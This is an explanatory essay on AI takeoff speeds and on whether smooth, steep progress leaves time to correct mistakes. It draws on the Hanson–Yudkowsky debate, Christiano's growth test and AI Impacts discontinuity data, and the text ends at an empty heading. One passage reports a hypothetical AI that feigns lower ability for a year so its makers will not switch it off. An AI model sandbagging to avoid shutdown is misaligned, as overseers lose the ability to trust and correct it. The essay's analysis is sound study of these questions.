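# Continuous but Fast AI Progress: Whether Smooth Trends Leave Time to Correct Mistakes

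## The debate over how AI would take off

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. For nearly two decades, researchers have argued about how long a takeoff would last and whether it would happen in small steps or one leap. People who expect small steps tend to think that dangerous behaviour will show up first in weak systems, where engineers can still study and fix it, while people who expect a leap think the fixes have to exist beforehand. The steps could also be small but follow each other so quickly that an early warning leaves very little time to respond.

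### Timelines, training compute and logarithmic graphs

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI-safety centre, distinguishes timelines, which concern when transformative AI arrives, from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens after that. A person can expect a short timeline and a long takeoff. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe now hold this view, expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) very soon but thinking it will change the physical world only slowly.

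Much of the evidence in the dispute concerns training compute, the number of calculations used to train an AI model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, example after example, until it does its task well, and developers have generally built more capable models by using more compute.

Training compute grows by multiplication, so researchers usually plot it on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Suppose a developer's largest training run uses 1 unit of compute this year and the figure rises tenfold each year, reaching 10,000 units in four years. On an ordinary axis, the first few points sit near the bottom and the last is far above them, because the final year adds 9,000 units and the first adds only 9. On a logarithmic axis, the same five points form a straight line, which can be extended to forecast the sixth. Both graphs are correct, but the straight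 line makes it easy to forget that the next step adds nine times the current level.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky, 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts debating whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book.

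Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for making tools and uses each improved tool to improve the next. It keeps the gains to itself and emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance, and used Douglas Engelbart as his test case. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build a rapidly improving set of computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Although Engelbart had an early grasp of the most powerful invention of his century, his team displaced nobody. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually accumulate across a big community of builders and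 users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds should escape the same limit. He also expected rivals to stay fairly close together, because information had leaked much more freely in the farming and industrial eras than at the origin of life, when one form eliminated every other.

Yudkowsky thought this record a poor guide, because every earlier process of improvement had depended on an underlying process that it could not change. Natural selection produced cats and beavers, which did almost nothing to alter natural selection. People invented science without rewriting their own brains. An AI that could rewrite its own program would not have this limit, and each gain could make the next one easier. He argued that below some threshold of ability such a system gets nowhere, much as a chimpanzee could not redesign its own brain, and that above the threshold its ability runs away. He compared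 it to a pile of uranium, which goes from subcritical to supercritical when somebody adds more uranium, though the physics stays the same. Extra hardware could push an AI past the threshold. Brain size in the human lineage grew about fivefold over some five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

The durations that people attach to Yudkowsky's view of AI takeoff mostly come from others. In Hanson's paraphrase, a single computer went from below human intelligence to being able to conquer the world "in a few days". The mathematician Haggstrom (2013) wrote of "weeks or even hours", and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's history of the dispute, gives anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. In the debate itself, Yudkowsky declined to put numbers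 on the trajectory, saying that real life would bring too many jumps and bottlenecks for such mathematics, and he kept to his qualitative prediction.

Hanson estimated from past trends that the next great innovation would bring an economy that doubles every month, though he is usually remembered as expecting slow change, on the pattern of the Industrial Revolution. When Yudkowsky objected to applying that figure regardless of which innovation came next, Hanson replied that he did not claim growth would be the same in every case. His figure was an overall estimate for someone who does not yet know which innovation is coming. An economy that doubles monthly grows about four-thousandfold in a year (2^12 = 4,096), along a smooth curve. Yudkowsky summarised Hanson's scenario, warning that he might be misrepresenting it, as a large population of specialised AIs that trade skills and grow together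 as if by compound interest, with a substantially shorter doubling time than today's. Hanson mainly denied that one machine or one team would leave everybody else behind, and the two men were closer on overall speed than their reputations suggest.

Yudkowsky also allowed for a path he thought less likely, in which programmers with only partial insight improve an AI "with something like smoothness", perhaps up to average human ability, while the AI cannot contribute much to its own design. The language models of the early 2020s looked more like this than like the self-rewriting program at the centre of his case. He did not believe such smooth progress could continue well past human level without setting off an intelligence explosion.

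### Bostrom's classes and Christiano's test

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the discussion its standard vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He treated takeoff as the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, and sorted the possibilities by calendar time. AI Impacts, a research group, lists his classes as follows:

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years.
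- A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days.

Bostrom's classes measure only how long a takeoff lasts, so a takeoff in any of them could be smooth or jumpy. The classes also require a start and end point, such as AGI and superintelligence, and Cotra calls both terms slippery.

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what their makers intend, published "Takeoff Speeds", an essay that defined takeoff by economic growth rather than by changes in the AI itself. He expected world output, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, to double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff. If output doubled in one year without that earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff would be fast. He also predicted that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one.

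World output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano was therefore predicting several years of growth unlike any on record, followed by even faster growth. The four-year doubling must be complete before the one-year doubling begins, because any four years that include a one-year doubling would otherwise pass the test, even in a fast takeoff. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

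In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short companion post, Christiano based his case on two claims: a "crappier" version of a thing is easier to build, and a crappier AGI would have almost as big an impact. If an AI could double the economy in a year, the first claim implies that somebody would have built a slightly worse one earlier. The second implies that the earlier system would already have pushed growth to nearly the same rate. The same argument applies to that system and to each one before it, back to AI with only a modest effect. By this reasoning, world output rises continuously, however steeply. Christiano thought that the history of technology supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

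Christiano considered the comparison of humans with chimpanzees the best argument against his view. The two species have similar brains, but only humans build spacecraft. If early AGI resembled a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless until a small further improvement made it overwhelming. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains in those abilities were still available. AI companies, he argued, will train their systems for usefulness and make such gains as soon as they can. Astral Codex Ten likens evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years, forgets to hire a sales department, and then goes from almost no sales to millions overnight. A company that cares about profit would not make that mistake. But Christiano also notes in his essay that features nobody optimises can change abruptly in human technology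 too. His answer is therefore much less reassuring about abilities that developers don't measure or train for.

Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay in September 2021, before he and Christiano discussed it. The commentary, which opens Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), mainly attacks the second claim, arguing that a precursor with 95% of the technology often has far less than 10% of the impact.

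Even if Christiano was right, some very quick takeoffs pass his test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy where AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table shows total output with human output fixed at 100.

| Years before or after AI output equals human output | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
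|---|---|---|---|
| 4 before | 1 | 101 | – |
| 3 before | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 before | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 1 before | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| Equal | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 after | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling comes in the last row. Total output grows from 101 to 200 over the four years before it, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so this world counts as a slow takeoff under the test. Yet three years before the explosive year, growth was 7%, a rate that fast-growing countries have often reached without anyone suspecting a new epoch.

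### The comfort, and the rejoinder

Many people found Christiano's prediction reassuring. He argued that a slow takeoff would have larger effects sooner, because weaker AI would have transformed the world before the most powerful systems existed. In the fast scenario, the world would look much as it did in 2018 until somebody gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Astral Codex Ten explains how the two scenarios differ for safety. If takeoff is gradual, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation turns deadly. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level, governments have time to get involved, and nobody has to get every detail right in advance. If takeoff is sudden, the conventional wisdom will still be that transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives, and researchers will have had to prepare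 their safety methods without trial and error.

The preference for a slow takeoff was strong enough to affect judgements about research. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, noted that AI modelled on the brain would be harder to understand and control, but that its opacity might also keep it from improving itself quickly. Because a slow takeoff seemed so much better, they suggested that people should perhaps prefer this kind of AI.

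The same reassurance later became an argument for building AGI sooner. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the strongest case its two authors, neither of them at OpenAI, could make for a view they associate with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On this view, a slow, continuous takeoff is safer, and it is more likely if AGI comes early. Time during the takeoff is also more valuable than time before it, so it makes sense to give up some time beforehand to gain more during the takeoff.

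Christiano was more cautious than many of the people he reassured. "Takeoff Speeds" describes the same advantages, a visible transformation and time for experiments and for policy-makers to respond, but warns that the process would take only a few years, in a world changing so quickly that people could easily fail unless they prepared. On Bostrom's timescales, that is a moderate takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Tom Davidson, who models the process, dislikes the word "slow" partly for this reason. Cotra's recent description of the "slow" view also has the world going from automated science to something unrecognisable within years.

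Some reply that progress could be as smooth as Christiano expects and still be too fast for people to correct mistakes. A common premise is that AI's inputs or abilities grow tenfold a year, which is a straight line on a logarithmic graph and highly predictable. Suppose that the first unmistakable sign of a problem appears in a system a hundred times weaker than a dangerous one. At tenfold a year, people then have two years to notice the sign, work out what it means, agree on a response and carry it out. If the gap is thirtyfold, they have about eighteen months. The weaker systems do come first, as Christiano said they would, but smooth progress doesn't guarantee any minimum time before the stronger ones arrive. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a third-tier journal reports some improvement on a benchmark,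 and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. At that pace, the climb from 15 to 200 takes about two years and four months.

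## Continuity, steepness and suddenness as separate properties

Continuity, steepness and suddenness are separate properties of AI progress. Continuity is how closely a new development follows the trend before it. Steepness is how much a quantity grows per year, given as a multiple or in orders of magnitude (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so tripling is about half of one). Suddenness is how abruptly the effects reach people, most of whom never watch the underlying number. An AI whose ability triples every year follows a regular trend, but the trend is steep, and someone who first looks at it in the seventh year will think the ability appeared suddenly. People arguing about takeoff often infer one of these properties from another, usually by concluding from a smooth graph that nobody will be surprised.

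### Continuity, measured in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain, minus the number of years it took. Suppose a quantity that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years, calls those between ten and a hundred years moderate, and calls anything bigger large.

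When the earlier trend is exponential, the same calculation uses logarithms:

years ahead = log(gain) ÷ log(yearly growth) − years passed

Whether a tenfold gain in one year is a jump depends on the earlier trend. If the quantity was already growing tenfold a year, the gain is one year's progress and the jump is zero. If it had been growing 1.4-fold a year, the gain is about seven years' progress, so it arrives nearly six years early. The table shows how quickly the jump shrinks as the earlier trend gets steeper.

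| Earlier growth per year | Years of progress in a tenfold gain | Years ahead, if the gain took one year | Gain in one year needed to be ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 6.8 | 5.8 | 40-fold |
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 2.3 | about 2,000-fold |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 1.1 | about 180,000-fold |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 0 | 100-billion-fold |

Even the jump in the first row falls short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and almost no jump on a steep trend could reach it. A comment under *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay that estimates how often technologies jump, illustrates this with an imaginary Manhattan Project for AI, which might cost about $1 trillion when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. The project would be ten thousand times larger, but at the rate AI compute was then growing, it would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend.

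The score measures how much time a jump takes away from people who relied on the trend. On a slow trend, they can lose centuries. If the trend is tenfold growth a year, a system a hundred times better than expected takes away two years, which may be most of the time they had. So a low score on a steep trend is weak reassurance.

Under AI Impacts' rules, a trend that stalls for a hundred years and then makes up all the missing progress at once scores zero. When growth speeds up, AI Impacts switches to a steeper trend at the new trend's third data point. A lasting acceleration can therefore count as a jump once or twice before the faster rate becomes the standard for judging later progress.

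How sudden an advance looks also depends on the shape of the trend it is compared with. The steamship Great Eastern seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship when it appeared in 1858. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it roughly 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the record sizes of British warships, which the paper used as a stand-in for all ships, followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before and which reaches infinity at a fixed date. On that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early, and the jumps in the warship record disappeared.

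The same choice comes up with AI. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the takeoff debate, starts its definition from world output over the last 10,000 years, which it says fits a hyperbolic pattern. In a passage reproduced in Astral Codex Ten, Christiano similarly describes AI as "just another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth" already under way. Against that baseline, an economy that doubles in four years, then in one, then in a few months is on trend. A person could therefore fully accept Christiano's claim about continuity and still expect growth to become explosive.

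### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) applied this measure to 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress and studied those for which they could find data. They also judged whether each earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a definite break from it.

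| | Ten years or more | A hundred years or more | A hundred years or more, and a clear break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 12 |

The ten events in the last column include the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. A third of the trends had at least one such break, but the researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat the figure as a loose upper limit. On average, a trend had one such break per thousand years.

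Many jumps appear on one measure but not on a closely related one. The telegraph cable of 1858 was over two thousand years ahead of trend for a message of 140 characters, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Grace found that features of individual products, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, while the other measures averaged 0.7. Only three of the measures tracked something like net value after costs, and none of those jumped. That fits Christiano's view that economic impact moves more smoothly than technical performance, but three is a very small sample, and Grace adds that these measures were the hardest to collect data on.

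Two of the cases came from AI. AlexNet, which made important progress in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a trend that was only two years long. Ratings of the best chess programs followed such a regular trend between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of it stands out. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds none of the arguments for a large jump in AI convincing enough to raise its probability above the very low rate for technology in general, but considers the question open.

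AI Impacts chose its cases because they looked abrupt, so *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried a less biased sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author read about each one and judged that 12 had seen a big discontinuity. He guessed that a stricter investigation would confirm a third of these, which gave 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. He raised this to perhaps 30% for AI and said he had no principled method for the adjustment. The 30% figure is therefore mostly one forecaster's judgement, but it suggests that big discontinuities are uncommon, though not extremely rare.

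Neither survey tries to estimate how often a smooth trend is also steep, but there is a hint that the two properties are linked. Fifteen of AI Impacts' 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, the intensity of the brightest artificial light had been growing by about half a percent a year. It jumped in 1943, when people first made flashes with argon gas, and then grew by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. Grace calls the link a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a warning of faster progress to come, and the steeper trend afterwards could matter more than the jump.

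### Suddenness and the last few steps

Suddenness depends on when a growing quantity starts to affect people. The earlier example from Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, illustrates this. The table lists the AI's effective IQ for each year from his starting point of 0.1 and places his two milestones at the nearest steps.

| Year | Ability score | Points gained in the year | What the public sees |
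|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | – | |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | |
| 4 | 8.1 | 5.4 | |
| 5 | 24.3 | 16.2 | A third-tier journal reports progress on a benchmark |
| 6 | 72.9 | 48.6 | |
| 7 | 218.7 | 145.8 | Everything in society changes |

Every row of this table is zero years ahead of trend by AI Impacts' measure, yet two-thirds of all the points come in the final year, as in any series that triples every year. Steepness determines how long the last climb takes. At 1.4-fold growth a year, going from 72.9 to 219 would take a little over three years, giving people much longer to get used to it.

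The example assumes a measure that doesn't exist. Real IQ scores rank people against each other, so it makes no sense to say that one has tripled. Alexander allows for this by supposing that people can measure the AI's ability only vaguely and indirectly, and that they identify the right scale afterwards. Progress is smooth on that scale, but people can't identify the trend in time to use it.

A smooth quantity can also have sudden effects when something else must first pass a threshold. Grace explains the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic this way. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing needs about 1,600 miles. Planes then improved in speed and range for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record. In 1919 their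 range became long enough, and a modified bomber crossed in about 16 hours, four times faster than the best liner. AI Impacts scores the flight as 351 years ahead of the trend for carrying a military load across the ocean.

Grace thinks people could have predicted the next such jump, the intercontinental missile. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a certain speed to cover a given distance. Anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have worked out that the first rocket able to cross the Atlantic would be far faster than any plane. That forecast was possible because the required speed could be calculated from physics in advance. For AI, nobody knows what score corresponds to the ability to design a weapon or run a company.

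According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky gives two further reasons why smooth progress could stay hidden. Governments may keep useful but imperfect AI off the market, so that weaker systems never show up in economic statistics. He has said seriously that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. An AI might also hide its ability. Alexander imagines one whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. If it expects people to switch it off once they know how close it is, its best plan is to seem less able for a year. The first reason requires only ordinary regulation, but the second requires an AI that already schemes against its makers, so it can't explain surprises before such systems exist.

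### Four hard cases

Continuity and steepness can combine in four ways. AI Impacts' cases include an example of each, though all four examples are hard to classify because each has some feature that fits a different combination.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous** | Chess programs, 1984–2018. No jump of more than ten years, but at some point along the line the programs overtook the best human player. | Land speed records after the first jet-propelled cars. The record went from rising 1.8 mph a year to rising 164 mph a year, with no jump of more than ten years against the whole record. |
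| **Discontinuous** | The Great Eastern, 1858. About 400 years ahead on an exponential trend, but by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. | Nuclear weapons, 1945. About 7,000 years ahead in energy released per weight, but not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction. |

The land speed records are the closest match to the worry about AI. Progress became about ninety times faster, but the new records came so close together that none was far from the average line through the whole history. A researcher who split the history into shorter trends would find four jumps, each equal to 12 to 25 years of progress at the previous rate. Which description is right depends on how long someone waits before accepting that the rate has changed, and Grace thinks the change of rate is the more basic fact.

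The Great Eastern shows that not every discontinuity is dangerous. Its owners never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years until a company bought it to lay telegraph cable. An AI system that jumped far ahead on some benchmark at a very high running cost, and that nobody improved on for years, would be the same kind of discontinuity.

Nuclear weapons are Yudkowsky's favourite comparison, and Christiano accepts them as the biggest exception to his rule. Their cost complicates the example, but there was still a jump, since Japan faced a weapon thousands of times more powerful for its weight than any before it. On this grid, the takeoff Yudkowsky described in 2008 belongs with the bomb. Christiano expected only a few years between the first great economic effects and the most powerful systems, so his takeoff belongs with the jet cars, despite the name "slow takeoff".

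### Whether any progress can be made to look smooth

Critics of the continuity view complain that its supporters can choose their measure after the event. The most contested case is AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten granted that its progress might look continuous if one plotted playing strength, for Go alone, inside DeepMind's London office, over four of the 54 years of research on computer Go. The commenter considered the whole approach useless because somebody can always find a group and a period that fit a straight line. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* compared the program with the earlier trend and found that other Go programs were already improving through deep learning, which slightly narrows the gap. In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano first put AlphaZero,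 a later DeepMind program, about six years ahead of schedule. He then recalculated using Elo, a rating of playing strength. AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and earlier programs had gained about 200 a year, so DeepMind had made sixteen years of progress in five. After allowing for better hardware and test conditions that favored AlphaZero, he settled on about ten years ahead, right at AI Impacts' threshold. When Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked Christiano's original scale with hindsight, Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed.

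That reply is the right kind of answer because it names a measure and so could turn out wrong, as Christiano's numbers for Go nearly did. A claim that some smooth measure always exists predicts nothing, because no result could contradict it. Christiano's prediction about world output can also be tested, because he fixed the quantity and the order of events years ahead. In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten records, he also offered to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its scores on any current benchmark. He said Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought those were the wrong ones.

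Even a measure chosen in advance may have no known connection with the effects people care about. In the comments on the published debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, which Alexander's post quotes, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT language models had mostly continued an old trend on Penn Treebank, a test of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern answered that nobody could tell from the trend what the models would be able to do. The test itself doesn't show why a model that scores 0.80 is useful, while one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy (lower is better). Yudkowsky called it a shell game to point to a smooth underlying trend and then promise smooth behaviour on the surface. He said people could know where on the trend the surface behaviour would jump only if they had watched the same thing happen on other planets.

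Gwern and Yudkowsky are right that a smooth benchmark offers little protection unless we know which scores correspond to which abilities. But that relationship was known in the missile case, and a developer can learn part of it by testing each new model for a specific dangerous ability as well as for its general score. Christiano's challenge also has force against Yudkowsky, who struggled to name a quantity that would show the jump before the end. The two eventually bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by a set date, and Alexander admitted he hadn't worked out how the result would bear on their dispute.

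People also disagree about what jumps in a discontinuity. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, which gives remarks by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, frames the dispute as whether early AGI will come from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems that start on much steeper ones. Grace replied that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the system before it, and that a jump during the training of a single system matters only if it produces such a gap. A new kind of system might begin well below the old kind, catch up without any visible break in the record, and then keep improving several times faster. Grace's measure would not detect the point where the new kind overtakes the old, but it would soon detect the steeper slope if the difference were big enough.

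### Why "slow takeoff" came to mean "smooth"

Much of the confusion between these properties comes from the word "slow". Christiano's test for a slow takeoff specifies the order of two doublings of world output but sets no minimum length for the whole process. Christiano also expected a fairly long wait before powerful AI arrived, so "slow" seemed to describe his whole outlook, and many readers took it to mean that there would be plenty of time.

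In a comment that closes Alexander's account of the dispute, Raemon, a regular participant in these debates, argued that the smooth takeoff Christiano expected wasn't rosier and might be more frightening. In a smooth takeoff the strategic situation keeps shifting, so nobody can make a careful plan and assume it will still fit when the time comes. He added that "dumb, boring" systems could kill everybody before self-improving ones appear.

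In 2024 Raemon objected to the term "slow takeoff". He wrote that he had long assumed it meant a takeoff that lasts longer, and he expected policy-makers to make the same mistake as they started to follow the subject. He preferred "smooth" and "sharp", but also accepted "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history and are harder to mistake for claims about dates. "Continuous" and "discontinuous" would have suited him too, but he doubted that people would stick to words with so many syllables.

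Several people who replied to him thought that "smooth" would mislead as well. One pointed out that what matters is the time from the first AI that could transform research to AI far beyond people in general, and that this time can be very short even when progress is smooth. If the first takes 3 × 10^33 calculations to train and the second takes 10^34, the gap is only about threefold, so developers might cross it in a year, even if the whole process began decades later than anyone now expects. "Long" and "short" takeoff would express this directly, but they sound too much like long and short timelines. Another person objected that "smooth", "soft" and "gradual" all suggest a process that ordinary people could follow and control. A third rejected paired labels altogether, because one person's "slow" means more than ten years and another's means more than six months, and proposed naming a starting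 point and an end point and giving the number of months or years between them. This is clumsier than a label, but it is the only one of these proposals that separates duration from smoothness without inviting a new misunderstanding.

Raemon also weakly expected smooth takeoffs to take less calendar time on average, because AI at each stage helps to build the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. Christiano's original essay made a related argument, that a slower takeoff means faster progress. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 on both paths, AI on the smooth path is already speeding up a great deal of research in 2036, while on the sharp path it is still a minor tool. The smooth path therefore reaches each intermediate level sooner. If Raemon is right about the feedback, it would also reach superintelligence before 2040.

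Yudkowsky disputed this in his 2021 commentary on the essay, calling Christiano's phrasing disingenuous. He said people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI to have its large effects later. Christiano counts backwards from superintelligence and Yudkowsky counts forwards from today, so both statements can be true. Which path is quicker depends on how much weaker AI speeds up AI development. Regulation may limit this effect less than Yudkowsky's point about it suggests. A government can keep driverless cars off the roads and their benefits out of the economy, but a program that helps an AI company write its own code generally doesn't need government permission. AI could therefore speed up its own development inside a few companies for years while economic statistics barely moved, and a smooth takeoff would still shock nearly everyone outside them.

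## The argument that a smooth trend can leave too little time

People who answer Christiano that smooth progress could still be too fast rely on four premises and draw one conclusion from them:

1. AI improves by a large multiple every year.
2. The warning distance is small. That is, AI needs only a modest further improvement to get from the first clear sign of a problem to the point where the problem is dangerous.
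3. Correction takes a long time, because people have to notice the sign, understand it, agree on a response and carry it out.
4. Nobody slows AI down in the meantime.
5. So AI becomes dangerous before people have corrected the problem.

"Dangerous" here means capable of irreversible harm, since people can usually repair smaller failures afterwards. None of the premises involves a jump, so a person can accept Christiano's whole case for continuity and still accept the conclusion. But the conclusion follows only if correction takes longer than AI takes to become dangerous after a warning. Ten years of correction is fast enough if AI needs twenty years to become dangerous. If AI improves tenfold each year, a warning that comes when it is a thousandfold short of dangerous leaves three years, which is too little if people need four.

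### How much time a warning gives

The comparison comes down to one formula:

time available in years = log10(danger level ÷ warning level) ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

The warning level is the AI ability at which people first clearly see a problem, and the danger level is the ability at which the problem becomes dangerous. Correction fails if it takes longer than AI takes to get from the first level to the second. Suppose the warning level is 10 and the danger level is 500, so the warning distance is fiftyfold. If ability grows tenfold a year, people have about twenty months to correct the problem. If it grows fourfold a year, they have about two years and ten months.

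Slow institutions need much earlier warnings than fast ones. If AI systems become ten times more powerful each year, people who take one year to correct a problem have to notice it in a system ten times weaker than the dangerous one. If they take three years, they have to notice it in one a thousand times weaker, and if they take five, a hundred thousand times weaker. A system that weak may not show the problem. An AI that can't make plans, for example, gives little evidence of what a better planner would try to do.

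The same calculation applies to a discontinuity. If AI jumps threefold between the warning and the danger, people lose about half an order of magnitude, or nearly six months at tenfold growth a year. At that growth rate, the jump matters less than whether the warning distance was thirtyfold or three-hundredfold.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of rapid AI progress, uses a related method. The forecasters list milestones in AI's ability to do AI research and estimate how long human researchers alone would need to get from each one to the next. They then estimate how much AI would speed up the work and simulate the result. The human-only time corresponds to the warning distance, and the speed-up to a faster growth rate.

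### An estimate from the game of Go

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects almost no warning before superintelligence. He thinks the human brain runs on a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack, and that somebody will eventually discover it and build a different kind of AI. He guesses that once this new kind of AI does anything impressive, developers will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, whereas AI 2027 forecasts millions. He expects the step from "seemingly irrelevant" AI to superintelligence to take at most about two years, and doesn't rule out a single week. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled Go player and then very little more to become far better than any human.

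Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed this in a comment under the essay. He estimated that a program like AlphaZero would need roughly 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman play. He wrote that this is very small in some ways but "not that small" in others.

He measured ability in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores spread around the average. He put a skilled player two standard deviations above the median player, or better than about 98% of players, and strongly superhuman play 7.5 above the median, or three beyond the best human. He judged that ten times more compute moved the program up by two to four standard deviations. Closing the 5.5-point gap would therefore take 1.4 to 2.75 orders of magnitude more compute, or about 24 to 560 times as much, which is close to the rounder range he gave.

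The rate of two to four came mainly from one training run of AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself. Between the 15th and 40th hours, it rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best, a gain of perhaps 1.9 standard deviations. By the 40th hour it had used a little under three times as much compute as by the 15th. Greenblatt had no figures for separate runs, each designed for its own amount of compute, so he estimated the rate informally from a graph of this single run.

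Greenblatt also didn't expect general AI to improve as fast as Go programs did. He expected AI near the level of top human experts to gain about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. He explained the figure in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, also from June 2025. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and it scored about one standard deviation higher on exams where the spread of human scores is known. The gain was 1.2 standard deviations on the American law-school admission test but only 0.5 on the SAT, a test for college applicants. Three successive OpenAI reasoning models, each with something like ten times the effective compute of the last, also gained about one standard deviation per step in competitive programming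 and a mathematics contest. Greenblatt attached "huge error bars" to the result.

A strongly superhuman system is 5.5 standard deviations above a skilled human. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, covering that distance takes about 4.6 orders of magnitude, or a 38,000-fold increase. The table shows how many years it would take to cover each distance. The last column uses Greenblatt's estimate of how fast effective compute has been growing.

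| Warning distance | Orders of magnitude | Years at 5-fold growth | Years at 10-fold growth | Years at 15-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 300-fold | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 38,000-fold | 4.6 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 |

Suppose people need three months to notice a problem, six months to understand it, a year to agree on a response and a year to carry it out, for a total of two years and nine months. With a thirtyfold distance, they are too late at all three growth rates. With a three-hundredfold distance, they finish in time only at fivefold growth. With the longest distance, they have at least a year to spare at all three rates.

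### The premise that changes the answer most

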